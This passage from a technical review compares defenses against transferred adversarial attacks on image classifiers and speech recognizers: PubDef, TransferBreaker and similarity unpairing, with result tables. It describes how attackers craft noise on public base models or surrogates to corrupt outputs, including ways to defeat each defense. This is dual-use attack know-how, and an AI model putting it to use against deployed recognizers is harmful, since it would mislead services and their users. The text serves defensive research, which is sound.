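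Sitawarin and colleagues also tried a divergence objective. They adapted TRS, which trains a group of models to have small and dissimilar input gradients, by keeping the public models fixed and training only the target. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model had 86.1 percent clean and 49.9 percent robust accuracy, both well below PubDef. They suggest that making gradients different is an indirect way to stop transferred attacks, and that training on the attacks themselves works better.

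### The same idea on fine-tuned vision transformers

Zheng and colleagues tried this kind of training on actual derivatives. They fine-tuned their three public bases on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples crafted on the base with either their own Downstream Transfer Attack (DTA) or PAP, a universal attack. They allowed changes of 4/255 in training and 10/255 in testing. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the rows without adversarial examples come from the paper's results for ordinary full fine-tuning.

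| Pre-training method | Adversarial examples in training | Clean | Under DTA | Under PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | None | 98.62 | 8.06 | 80.29 |
| AugReg | DTA | 90.50 | 87.75 | 90.52 |
| AugReg | PAP | 97.69 | 26.25 | 97.89 |
| MAE | None | 98.22 | 10.08 | 10.02 |
| MAE | DTA | 96.44 | 94.52 | 93.82 |
| MAE | PAP | 96.45 | 96.25 | 97.10 |
| DINO | None | 98.77 | 25.18 | 91.57 |
| DINO | DTA | 89.08 | 88.13 | 89.72 |
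| DINO | PAP | 98.28 | 24.35 | 98.36 |

Training on DTA examples protected all three derivatives against both attacks, even though the changes to the images could be much larger in testing than in training. Clean accuracy fell by 8 to 10 points with the AugReg and DINO bases but by less than 2 with MAE. Training on PAP examples reduced clean accuracy less, but the AugReg and DINO derivatives still got about three quarters of DTA images wrong. PAP had done little damage to those two derivatives before this training, so they probably learned little from its examples. PAP was a strong attack on the MAE derivative, and training on it protected that derivative against DTA as well.

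The choice of attack in training therefore seems to matter greatly. But this was a small experiment on one dataset, and every test attack used the same base model as the training examples. Zheng and colleagues did not test an attacker who trained a copy of the defended model.

### Models and attacks absent from training

PubDef did better than this against unfamiliar attacks. It used projected gradient descent on three or four source models in training, so the defended model was trained on at most four of the 264 attacks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.3 percent under the strongest attack used in training to 88.6 percent under the strongest of all 264. The same comparison gave a fall from 52.6 to 50.8 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 70.6 to 63.0 percent on ImageNet. The test was not entirely independent, because the defender's swaps on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet depended on attacks from the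 same public models.

Combining source models did not help the attacker either. Sitawarin and colleagues built three ensembles, each with one source model from every group, and ran all 11 algorithms on them. The best of these attacks reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 91.7 percent, a smaller drop than the best single-model attack caused. The researchers left more sophisticated ensemble attacks to future work.

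The PubDef paper suggests that transferred attacks resemble one another enough for a few examples to cover most of them. For each of three CIFAR-10 images, about 15 directions accounted for 90 percent of the variation among attacks from each of the two groups of adversarially trained models. This is less striking given that each group contained only 44 attacks. Attacks from ordinary models hardly resembled one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04, yet PubDef resisted those too.

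Protection was much weaker when training left out a whole group of source models. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 88.6 to 56.9 percent without a corruption-resistant model, and to 60.1 percent without one trained against changes of limited total size. The strongest attack always came from the missing group. PubDef seems to generalize well to new models of a familiar kind, but an attacker who found a public model trained in a new way could do considerably more damage.

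### Query and white-box attacks

With the target's own weights, projected gradient descent reduced PubDef's accuracy to zero. PubDef evidently turns the input gradient more than it shrinks it.

PubDef also did poorly against query attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues tested it with the Square attack, which tries random changes to an image and keeps those that lower the model's confidence in the correct answer. After 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, PubDef was 8.8 percent accurate, compared with 67.3 percent for the adversarially trained model and 0.2 percent for the undefended one. On CIFAR-100, PubDef scored 0.3 percent, slightly worse than no defense.

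To defend against queries, the paper combines PubDef with a separate defense that adds random noise to each input. With the larger of two noise levels, PubDef's CIFAR-10 accuracy after 1,000 queries rose to 79.8 percent, close to the adversarially trained model's 78.9 percent with the same noise. But the noise also lowered PubDef's clean accuracy from 96.1 to 88.9 percent, only 3.9 points above the adversarially trained model. A defender who needs protection from queries therefore loses most of PubDef's advantage in clean accuracy.

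### A surrogate trained with PubDef

Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a determined attacker could probably collect suitable data, train a private surrogate and perhaps bypass the defense. They did not test this by training a surrogate with PubDef.

The PubDef team trained one of its 24 source models for CIFAR-10 and four of its source models for CIFAR-100 itself, because public versions were hard to find. These models show what happens when an attacker trains an ordinary surrogate privately. Attacks from them did no more damage than the strongest attacks in the main results. A private surrogate is therefore not enough by itself, and the attacker probably needs one that resembles the target more closely.

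A later paper, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025), supports this. It reports nine transfer attacks on 181 image models. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended surrogate raised average error by 4.61 points, and the best from a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19 points. Against undefended targets, undefended surrogates worked better. The defended surrogate's robustness made little difference, so whether the surrogate and target are both defended or both undefended seems to matter more.

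In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among purifiers, which try to remove adversarial changes from an image before classification. Attacks crafted through one purifier succeeded against others 80.4 percent of the time on average, with changes of at most 4/255. The surrogate and the target used the same classifier behind the purifier, which made the attacks somewhat easier.

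Neither study tested PubDef, but a surrogate trained with it would probably be a serious threat. PubDef is a different training method, so its models may behave like a group that the defender's source models don't include. Nafez and colleagues found that the same kind of training gave speech recognizers only limited protection once the attacker trained a surrogate with the defender's method. A defender could train one PubDef model, add it to the source models and train a second, but an attacker who knew the procedure could do the same.

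## Speech recognition fine-tuned to resist attacks from its base: TransferBreaker

Nafez and colleagues designed TransferBreaker to defend speech recognizers fine-tuned from public base models. It uses training much like PubDef's and adds two components to make up for that training's weaknesses.

### Word error rate

Word error rate, or WER, is the usual measure of a speech recognizer's mistakes. It comes from aligning the recognizer's transcript with the correct one and counting the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). With N for the number of words in the correct transcript,

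WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

A lower WER is better. It can exceed 100 percent because a transcript can contain any number of extra words. In one of the paper's examples, an attacked recognizer transcribed a three-word Polish phrase as five malformed fragments. That makes three substitutions and two insertions, so the WER is 5/3, or 167 percent.

Whisper writes its transcript one token at a time, basing each token partly on what it has already written. An attack can make it repeat phrases in a loop or write fluent text unrelated to the recording. One attacked Whisper model transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. A reader could not tell from such a transcript alone that it was wrong. The other recognizers in the study label short slices of audio one after another, so their mistakes tend to be broken or missing words near the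 audio that caused them.

### The attack on undefended recognizers

Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper-medium, Whisper-large-v3-turbo, wav2vec2 XLSR and MMS-1B, four public models with about 300 million to 1 billion parameters. The last two are multilingual and work directly on raw audio. For each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, they used about 30 hours of training speech and 4 hours of test speech from Common Voice, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud.

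The attacker has the public base model and the correct transcript of a recording, and runs 50 steps of projected gradient descent on the recording to raise the base's loss on that transcript. The added noise is limited to a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 decibels, or about 1/500 of the power of the speech. The amplitude at any point in the recording may change by at most about 1/22 of the speech's typical level. A listener might hear a faint hiss in the pauses.

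The attack raised average word error rate from 16.4 to 92.6, and Nafez and colleagues describe it as close to white-box strength. That description is plausible at such high error rates, although they report white-box results only for defended models.

Nafez and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. Going from 30 hours to 1,000 steadily improved accuracy on clean recordings but lowered WER under attack by only four or five points, to about 82. Cleaning the audio before transcription helped somewhat more. With Whisper-medium in Portuguese, a standard speech denoiser reduced WER under attack from 83.6 to 62.5. A diffusion-based purifier, which removes noise in many small steps, reduced it to 54.4 but raised WER on clean recordings from 12.5 to 29.4.

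### Base-AFT: training on attacks from the frozen base

Base adversarial fine-tuning, or Base-AFT, is the simplest part of the method. The defender uses a frozen copy of the public base to craft adversarial recordings, then trains the derivative to transcribe them correctly. The derivative's own base is the only source model, but as with PubDef, the training can succeed by changing the direction of the derivative's input gradient without reducing its magnitude.

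Each training example takes ten steps of projected gradient descent with momentum, so each step follows a running total of the gradients so far, not just the latest one. The noise limit in training is 22 decibels, which allows about 1.8 times the amplitude used in testing. Nafez and colleagues chose the louder noise to make up for using fewer steps, and they used the same limit to train every defense they compared.

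Base-AFT worked much better against the base-surrogate attack than ordinary adversarial fine-tuning did. Averaged over the nine settings for which the paper gives both results, WER under attack was 27.3 with Base-AFT and 42.6 with adversarial fine-tuning. Clean WER was also lower, at 18.9 compared with 21.2. (These averages are calculated from the paper's individual results.)

Nafez and colleagues argue that adversarial fine-tuning is too demanding for a speech recognizer. Whisper chooses among more than 50,000 possible tokens at every step of a long transcript, and training it to ignore every small change to the audio constrains it more than is needed to defend against this attacker. With Whisper-medium in Polish, doubling adversarial fine-tuning from four epochs to eight reduced WER under attack only from 44.0 to 41.5, while four epochs of Base-AFT brought it to 22.4.

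Base-AFT has an advantage because it trains on nearly the same attack as the test uses. This is a sensible defense against an attacker who has only the base model, but the test doesn't show what happens when the attacker has something better.

### A penalty tied to the base's clean representation

A recognizer's encoder turns a recording into a long list of numbers, its latent representation, from which the rest of the model produces text. Nafez and colleagues noticed that the attacks which caused the most transcription errors also tended to move this representation the farthest. They therefore added a penalty on the movement:

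latent penalty = (1/n) × ‖derivative's representation of the altered recording − base's representation of the clean recording‖²

Here n is the number of values in the representation, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences. Suppose the representation had only one value. The frozen base gives 1.0 for the clean recording, while the derivative gives 1.2 for the clean recording and 1.7 for the altered one. The penalty is (1.7 − 1.0)² = 0.49. The difference of 0.7 is the sum of the 0.5 by which the attack moved the derivative's value and the 0.2 by which fine-tuning had already moved it away from the base. Lowering the penalty therefore tends to make the derivative less sensitive to the attack and also to keep it near the base.

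The paper calls this penalty latent Jacobian regularization. The Jacobian here is a table of the rates at which each latent value changes with each input value. For small input changes, it predicts how far an attack will move the representation. Training does not require calculating the Jacobian itself.

Nafez and colleagues also tried measuring the movement from the derivative's own clean representation, without using the base. The table shows WER under the base-surrogate attack for each version.

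| Setting | No latent penalty | Tied to the derivative itself | Tied to the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, Whisper-medium | 28.4 | 26.6 | 24.2 |
| Polish, wav2vec2 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 24.8 |
| Portuguese, Whisper-medium | 26.0 | 24.0 | 21.7 |
| Portuguese, wav2vec2 | 34.5 | 33.8 | 32.7 |

Penalizing differences between the fine-tuned model's features and the base's on clean recordings gave the lowest error rate in all four settings, with little change in clean WER. A fine-tuned model can therefore resist attacks from the base without moving away from it. A model that copied the base's features for every input would share its weakness, but the penalty applies only to clean recordings. Two functions can agree at a point and have different slopes there, as y = x and y = 1 do at x = 1. Similarly, a fine-tuned model can keep the base's useful representation of ordinary speech without reacting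 to noise as the base does.

Earlier work on images used a penalty of this form. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), a method called FARE trains CLIP's image encoder so that its features for altered images stay close to the original encoder's features for unaltered ones. FARE needs no labels, and if the new encoder matches the original on unaltered images, it can replace the original in a larger system without retraining the rest. *LORE* (2025) reports that with larger alterations, such training is unstable early on and accuracy on unaltered images drops substantially.

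The latent penalty reduced transcription errors less than it reduced movement in the representation. For wav2vec2 in Polish, it cut the expected squared movement by about 90 percent, from 5,041 to 529, but WER under attack fell only from 26.5 to 24.8.

### HybridGrad: mixing the base's and the derivative's gradients

Base-AFT and the latent penalty gave only limited protection against an attacker who trained a surrogate by the same method. Nafez and colleagues concluded that the derivative also needed some general robustness, so they added training examples crafted with the gradients of both models.

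With b and d again for the input gradients of the base and the derivative, and |b| and |d| for the sums of their absolute values, each step uses the direction

(1 − w) × b/|b| + w × d/|d|

Dividing by |b| and |d| stops the larger gradient from dominating. The weight w rises from 0.05 in the first of the ten steps to 0.5 in the last, so the base always gets at least half the weight. The defender adds this direction to the running total, then moves each audio value up or down by a fixed amount, according to the total's sign.

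In a simplified example with a limit of 0.1 and no momentum, the base gradient is (3, −1, 2) and the turned derivative gradient is (2, 2, −1). An attack that uses only the base's signs changes the input by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the base's loss by 0.6 and lowers the derivative's by 0.1. With w at 0.5, the mixed direction is about (0.45, 0.12, 0.07). All three signs are positive, so the attack changes the input by (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). This raises the base's loss by 0.4 and the derivative's by 0.3, both less than the maximum possible within the limit.

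Changes that harm both models are a reasonable target because the attacker's surrogate starts as the base model and becomes more like the derivative as it trains. An attack crafted on the surrogate is likely to use weaknesses that all three models share. Nafez and colleagues offer a mathematical account of this. They say it describes what HybridGrad favors, and they do not claim that every example HybridGrad produces exploits a shared weakness.

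The order of mixing seems to matter less than the paper's explanation suggests. With Whisper-medium in Polish, starting with the base and moving toward the derivative gave a WER of 44.1 under the surrogate's attack, and the reverse order gave 44.8. Weighting the two gradients equally throughout was worse, at 49.0.

### The total loss and the training time

At each training step, the defender picks one of the two kinds of adversarial recording with equal probability, either crafted on the base alone or with HybridGrad, and trains on

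loss = loss on the clean recording + 4 × loss on the altered recording + 2.5 × latent penalty

Using both kinds at every step would slow training for little benefit. With Whisper-medium in Polish, it lowered WER under the base attack from 24.2 to 23.8 and raised total training time from 20.8 to 40.5 hours.

TransferBreaker trains much more slowly than ordinary fine-tuning. On one RTX 4090 graphics card with about 30 hours of Polish speech, one epoch of Whisper-medium took 5.20 hours with TransferBreaker, about 12 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning (0.42 hours) and 1.8 times as long as adversarial fine-tuning (2.91 hours). Peak memory rose from 17.2 to 21.7 gigabytes, mainly because the card must hold the frozen base as well as the derivative. For a dataset of this size, the four epochs still take less than a day on a consumer card, and the finished model runs no slower than an undefended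 one.

### Results against attacks from the base

The table gives WER for all 12 combinations of model and language. "Attacked" refers to the base-surrogate attack.

| Language and base | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarial fine-tuning, clean | Adversarial fine-tuning, attacked | TransferBreaker, clean | TransferBreaker, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, Whisper-medium | 9.6 | 86.7 | 12.9 | 44.0 | 12.0 | 24.2 |
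| Polish, wav2vec2 | 12.2 | 86.2 | 17.3 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 24.8 |
| Polish, MMS-1B | 8.9 | 84.0 | 12.4 | 28.7 | 10.7 | 17.2 |
| Polish, Whisper-turbo | 9.6 | 68.4 | 10.8 | 32.2 | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Portuguese, Whisper-medium | 12.5 | 83.6 | 16.1 | 42.9 | 15.1 | 21.7 |
| Portuguese, wav2vec2 | 19.8 | 109.9 | 26.4 | 41.9 | 23.9 | 32.7 |
| Portuguese, MMS-1B | 14.2 | 97.9 | 18.2 | 34.5 | 16.4 | 23.1 |
| Portuguese, Whisper-turbo | 12.6 | 75.8 | 12.9 | 45.3 | 12.7 | 19.3 |
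| Arabic, Whisper-medium | 24.7 | 110.0 | 28.1 | 58.4 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Arabic, wav2vec2 | 22.9 | 105.1 | 28.2 | 48.5 | 26.4 | 36.8 |
| Arabic, MMS-1B | 24.7 | 97.3 | 31.0 | 50.9 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Arabic, Whisper-turbo | 24.9 | 106.1 | 28.8 | 52.6 | 26.3 | 38.0 |
| **Average** | **16.4** | **92.6** | **20.3** | **42.8** | **18.9** | **27.8** |

TransferBreaker had the lowest word error rate (WER) under attack in every setting. On average, the attack added 8.9 points to its clean WER, compared with 22.5 points for adversarial fine-tuning and 76.2 for no defense. It also made fewer errors on clean speech than adversarial fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 settings.

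TransferBreaker still makes recognition of clean speech considerably worse in some cases. The average WER rose from 16.4 to 18.9, or about 15 percent more errors, and for Whisper-medium in Polish the increase was 25 percent. An organization that expects few attacks would notice the extra errors every day. TransferBreaker partly makes up for them by making fewer errors when the audio is poor. With Polish speech compressed for a mobile phone line, the defended Whisper-medium had a WER of 15.6, compared with 17.8 for the ordinary one.

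These results do not seem to depend on the test attack being weak. Nafez and colleagues tried seven other attacks on three of the bases in Polish and Portuguese, including several designed to transfer well. The largest difference came from ordinary projected gradient descent with 1,000 steps, which raised WER for Whisper-medium in Portuguese from 21.7 to 25.3. TransferBreaker also worked with much less data. On Finnish, with about 2.5 hours of recordings before augmentation, it reduced Whisper-medium's WER under attack from 96.3 to 26.0 but raised clean WER from 15.8 to 17.6.

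### Results against a same-recipe surrogate

Nafez and colleagues then tested an attacker who has a surrogate trained with the same recipe on Multilingual LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook recordings. The attacker has neither the derivative's weights nor its training data, and never queries the derivative.

They ran the surrogate test on Polish and Portuguese with Whisper-medium, wav2vec2 and MMS-1B. The averages for all 12 settings are therefore not a fair comparison, so the table below uses only those six settings. Its figures are averages calculated from the paper's individual results, except for the 45.0 in the last column, which is the paper's own average.

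| Training method | Clean WER | Attacked from the base | Attacked from the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.9 | 91.4 | not reported |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 17.2 | 37.6 | 45.0 |
| Base-AFT | 15.2 | 23.0 | 56.7 |
| Base-AFT and latent penalty | 15.2 | 21.2 | 56.0 |
| Base-AFT and adversarial fine-tuning | 16.5 | 28.9 | 45.2 |
| Base-AFT and HybridGrad | 15.9 | 26.6 | 44.5 |
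| TransferBreaker (Base-AFT, HybridGrad and latent penalty) | 15.8 | 24.0 | 43.1 |

Base-AFT does much better than adversarial fine-tuning against the base attack, but much worse against the surrogate attack. Compared with the base attack, the surrogate raises Base-AFT's WER by about 34 points and that of adversarial fine-tuning by only 7. This would be expected if Base-AFT mainly turns the derivative's input gradient away from the base's. Training a surrogate the same way apparently turns its gradient in a similar direction, so the attack regains much of the effectiveness it had lost to the defense. The latent penalty does almost nothing to prevent this.

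TransferBreaker keeps most of Base-AFT's protection against the base and does far better than Base-AFT against the surrogate. Its advantage over adversarial fine-tuning shrinks from 13.6 points against the base to 1.9 against the surrogate. Most of that 1.9 comes from better performance on clean speech, since the surrogate's attack adds nearly the same amount to each model's clean WER (27.3 points for TransferBreaker and 27.8 for adversarial fine-tuning). The paper has no error bars because repeating the training would have cost too much, so a difference of one or two points could easily be chance.

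How HybridGrad mixes gradients also seems to matter less than using the derivative's gradient at all. Under the surrogate's attack, Base-AFT combined with adversarial fine-tuning had a WER of 45.2, compared with 44.5 for Base-AFT with HybridGrad. HybridGrad's advantage was somewhat larger under the base's attack, where its WER was 26.6, compared with 28.9 for adversarial fine-tuning.

Nafez and colleagues describe training the attacker's surrogate with the TransferBreaker procedure, but do not make clear whether they trained separate surrogates with Base-AFT and adversarial fine-tuning to attack those models. This makes the comparisons harder to interpret, because if they used TransferBreaker surrogates throughout, a same-recipe attack on the other two models could do more damage than the table shows.

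The choice between Base-AFT and TransferBreaker is still fairly easy. TransferBreaker is about one point worse against an attacker with only the base, but about 14 points better against one with the surrogate. Its clean WER is 0.6 points higher, and it takes longer to train. The choice between TransferBreaker and adversarial fine-tuning depends more on whether the defender expects unsophisticated attackers, against whom TransferBreaker has a clear lead.

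### How much each kind of knowledge helps the attacker

Nafez and colleagues also measured how the attack on TransferBreaker improves as the attacker knows more. They trained one surrogate with exactly the same base, data, procedure and settings as the derivative, so that only the random seed differed. They then ran a white-box attack on the derivative itself. The table gives the WER for each attack.

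| Model used to craft the attack | Polish, Whisper-medium | Polish, wav2vec2 | Portuguese, Whisper-medium | Portuguese, wav2vec2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public base | 24.2 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 32.7 |
| Surrogate trained on the attacker's own data | 44.1 | 40.7 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Surrogate trained on the derivative's data | 48.6 | 45.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| The derivative (white-box) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 58.3 | 61.0 |

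For Whisper-medium in Polish, an attacker who knows the training recipe and has some other Polish speech can raise WER from 24.2 to 44.1, about 60 percent of the way from the base attack to the white-box attack. Arakelyan and colleagues found that, for undefended image models, a surrogate trained by nearly the same recipe was no better on average than the base alone. Here the surrogate is much better, because the defense separates the fine-tuned model from the base but not from other models trained the same way.

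Keeping the training data secret protects the model much less. In all four settings, surrogates trained on the derivative's own data raised WER by 4.4 or 4.5 points more than surrogates trained on other data. An attacker who has only audiobooks can evidently attack a model trained on volunteers' recordings quite well, and vice versa, even though the two differ in speakers, microphones and background noise.

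The white-box attack adds another 8 or 9 points in most settings. TransferBreaker has no secret key, so a copy trained with the same recipe and data differs from the derivative only because of randomness in training. This randomness gives some protection, but the defender cannot choose how much, and an attacker could train several copies to look for weaknesses they share.

Nafez and colleagues tested a limited version of this idea. Their attack looked for changes that would harm six checkpoints from different stages of one surrogate's training. It took about 12 times as much gradient computation as the single-surrogate attack and raised TransferBreaker's WER by two or three points. For Whisper-medium in Polish, the ensemble attack raised TransferBreaker's WER from 44.1 to 46.4 and Base-AFT's from 57.6 to 60.2. Checkpoints from one training run share a random seed and much of their history,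 so they probably resemble one another more than separately trained surrogates would. An attack using several independent surrogates trained on the derivative's own data might get closer to the white-box result.

Averaged over these four settings, white-box WER was 57.8 for TransferBreaker, 57.6 for adversarial fine-tuning and about 65.6 for Base-AFT. TransferBreaker seems to have reduced the derivative's overall sensitivity about as much as adversarial fine-tuning did, and reduced it further in the directions of the base's gradient. Base-AFT also reduced overall sensitivity, as well as changing the gradient's direction. Ordinary fine-tuned models averaged a WER of 91.6 in the same settings under the base attack alone, and a white-box attack on them would presumably do at least as much damage.

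### Attacks outside these tests

All the attacks in the TransferBreaker experiments are meant only to make the transcript wrong. Nafez and colleagues did not test targeted attacks, which make the recognizer write a sentence the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are harder because they must get a whole sequence of words right, but one that succeeds could do more harm, for instance by giving a false command to a voice assistant.

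Researchers once thought targeted attacks hardly transferred between speech recognizers. *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* traced the difficulty to six factors, including the types of input and output. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, found that newer recognizers first trained on unlabeled speech (self-supervised pre-training) were much more vulnerable. They scored an attack by how closely the transcript matched the attacker's sentence. Among wav2vec2 models fine-tuned from one pre-trained model on 1, 10 or 960 hours of speech, attacks crafted on one model had character-level scores of 43 to 81 percent on another. Two random sentences would score only about 15 to 20 percent. These models had no defense, and the attacks transferred between models fine-tuned from the same base, not from a base to its derivative.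 Still, the result suggests that targeted attacks are a realistic threat in TransferBreaker's setting too.

A model that transcribed every altered recording correctly would also be safe from targeted attacks. TransferBreaker still transcribes many of them incorrectly. Its lower error rates probably make targeted attacks harder, but how much harder is unknown.

Another gap is that Nafez and colleagues' threat model excludes queries, both for the attacker who has only the base and for the one who knows the defense. Brau and colleagues (2025) found in *TransferBench* that using a few queries to refine an example crafted on a surrogate gave little or no benefit. However, an attack that relied mainly on queries broke PubDef with 1,000 queries per image. TransferBreaker may do better because it reduces sensitivity more generally, but a public transcription service should not assume so without testing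 it.

The noise limit excludes other attacks too. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn a recording into features with WavLM, a public speech model, and turn the features back into audio with a vocoder, a network that generates speech. They adjust the features until the public Whisper-small model makes mistakes on the audio, then run other recognizers on it. On English speech, four adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small had WERs between 67.2 and 71.3 under this attack, compared with 30.3 to 39.1 under the strongest attack that added noise directly to the recording.

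Liao and colleagues limit the change to the features, so the new audio can differ from the original by far more than a 27-decibel limit would allow. Their attack is less strictly controlled, and they did not test it on TransferBreaker. But an attacker need not stay within the defender's noise limit if the speech still sounds natural, and TransferBreaker trains only on added noise.

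## Penalizing gradient similarity: similarity unpairing

PubDef and Base-AFT change the direction of a model's input gradient indirectly, by training the model on adversarial examples crafted on public models. A more direct method is to compute the input gradients of the protected model and a public model during training and penalize their similarity. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, used this penalty, which they call similarity unpairing, to protect large private models from attacks built on smaller published versions. In their best experiment, it stopped nearly all transferred attacks and lowered accuracy by about one point, but it was much less effective on a larger dataset.

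### When the defender publishes the surrogate

Companies often run a large model on their servers and put a compressed version on users' devices, for example to filter images without uploading them. An attacker who extracts the on-device model can use it to craft adversarial examples and send them to the server. Hong and colleagues studied 19 pairs of server and on-device image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

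Compression that takes little compute gave the attacker the most help. Quantization stores a model's numbers with less precision (8 bits here) and barely changes what the model computes. Hong and colleagues used the quantized CIFAR-10 model as the surrogate in P-RGF, an attack that combines a surrogate's gradient with queries to the target. The attack succeeded on every image, with an average of 14 queries. Without a surrogate, it succeeded on 28 percent of images and averaged 3,047 queries. The on-device models from Amazon's SageMaker Edge, a commercial service, were functionally identical to the server models, so they gave the attacker the same advantage.

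For attacks without queries, Hong and colleagues defined the relative fooling rate, which compares the accuracy lost to a transferred attack with the accuracy lost to a white-box attack:

relative fooling rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under the transferred attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under the white-box attack)

Suppose a server model has 92 percent clean accuracy, 47 percent under the transferred attack and 2 percent under the white-box attack. The transferred attack lowers accuracy by 45 points and the white-box attack lowers it by 90, so the relative fooling rate is 45/90, or 0.5. A rate of 1 means that the surrogate is as useful to the attacker as the target's own weights.

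This measure detects changes in the gradient's direction but largely misses reductions in its size. A defense that makes the target less sensitive weakens both attacks, so the ratio can stay at 1 while the model becomes much safer. When Hong and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 server model on adversarial examples, the quantized copy still had a relative fooling rate of 1.00, although P-RGF's success with it fell from 100 to 64 percent. The ratio suits their purpose, which was to measure how much publishing a model adds to the risk, but it is less suitable for comparing unpairing with adversarial training.

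### The penalty

Similarity unpairing keeps the server model fixed and fine-tunes the published one on

loss = classification loss + λ × similarity between the two models

The weight λ sets how much the similarity counts. Hong and colleagues compared the models' outputs, their features just before the final layer, and their input gradients, using cosine similarity in each case. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

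Of the three, input-gradient similarity best predicted how well attacks transferred between undefended models. Ordinary fine-tuning did little to reduce transfer. After 200 more epochs without the penalty, a copy of the CIFAR-10 server model still had a relative fooling rate of about 1.0 under ten steps of projected gradient descent.

With the penalty on input gradients, 20 epochs were enough, about a tenth of the server model's original training. Each step takes more computation than an ordinary one, because training has to differentiate a gradient. The table shows the results for a full-size CIFAR-10 model with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. P-RGF used at most 4,000 queries per image.

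| Penalty weight | Clean accuracy of the published model | Relative fooling rate, one step | Relative fooling rate, ten steps | Average queries | Query attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 29 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 135 | 100% |
| 1 | 91% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 3,412 | 15% |
| 10 | 72% | 0.22 | 0.86 | 192 | 97% |

At a weight of 1, the penalty made the published model almost useless as a surrogate. The white-box attack reduced the server model's accuracy to about zero, so a relative fooling rate of 0.09 means that the server model still classified about 83 percent of the transferred examples correctly. The average of 3,412 queries seems to count each failed attempt as 4,000 queries. If so, the failures alone contribute about 3,400, and the average mostly reflects the 15 percent success rate. It does not mean that a typical successful attack took thousands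 of queries.

The penalty affects only the published model, and an attacker could use a different surrogate. Hong and colleagues also trained a new model from scratch with the server model's architecture, and its relative fooling rate was 0.66. An attacker with suitable data would do much better with such a model than with the unpaired one. This is still a good result for a company deciding whether to publish, because the attacker could have trained that model anyway.

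Penalizing output similarity worked less well, with relative fooling rates of 0.61 to 0.67 at weights of 0.1 and above. Penalizing feature similarity left the rate at 1.00 at every weight. A likely reason is that a network can rearrange its features without changing what it computes. Suppose fine-tuning swaps a network's two features, so that an image's features change from (5, 0) to (0, 5). The cosine similarity between them is 0, but if the final layer's two columns of weights are swapped to match, the outputs and input gradients stay the same for every image. Hong and colleagues point out that such rearrangements make features a poor measure of similarity. When they applied the feature penalty while training a model from scratch, transfer fell, but accuracy also fell, to between 77 and 81 percent.

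### Opposed gradients

Hong and colleagues' penalty is lowest when the cosine similarity is −1, where the gradients point in opposite directions. This is a poor goal because an attacker who knows about the defense can subtract the change instead of adding it. Suppose the published model's gradient is (3, 3) and the attacker may change each value by 0.1. The table gives the first-order rise in the private model's loss for three possible gradients of equal length.

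| Private model's gradient | Cosine similarity | Attacker adds the change | Attacker subtracts the change | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), aligned | 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| (−2, −2), opposed | −1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (2, −2), perpendicular | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

An attacker who doesn't know whether the gradients are aligned or opposed can submit both versions of the input. Only perpendicular gradients give protection, but the signed penalty ranks them halfway between the worst case and the best. Using the absolute value of the cosine would fix this, because the penalty would then be lowest when the cosine is 0.

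After unpairing, the surrogate's gradient was probably of little use to an attacker in either direction, as would be expected if it were close to perpendicular to the target's. P-RGF tries directions close to the surrogate's gradient and measures how the target's outputs respond, so it should correct for a reversed sign. It succeeded on only 15 percent of images, fewer than with no surrogate at all. The low fooling rate at a weight of 1 is weaker evidence because opposed gradients could in principle also explain it, and Hong and colleagues did not test a reversed attack or report how similar the gradients were after unpairing.

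Opposed gradients also don't explain the failure at a weight of 10. They could account for the query attack's recovery to 97 percent, but then an ordinary attack, which adds its changes, should have failed. Instead, its relative fooling rate was 0.86. The one-step rate was only 0.22, so the penalty may have changed the gradient at the original images but left it similar a short distance away, where a ten-step attack soon arrives. Fine-tuning may also have become unstable, since accuracy fell by 20 points. A model trained from scratch with the same weight reached 89 percent accuracy and a relative fooling rate of 0.04, so a heavy penalty is not always harmful. Hong and colleagues do not explain the failure. A defender would need to test several weights against a multi-step attack, since a larger weight can leave the model less accurate and easier to exploit.

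### Compressed models and ImageNet

The best result came from a full-size model, which is too large for the devices the method is meant for, so Hong and colleagues tried combining unpairing with compression. Accuracy fell to 68 percent when they unpaired the CIFAR-10 model and then quantized it, but stayed at 91 percent when they quantized it first. With quantization first, the relative fooling rate under the ten-step attack was 0.31, well above 0.09 but below the 0.66 of a newly trained surrogate.

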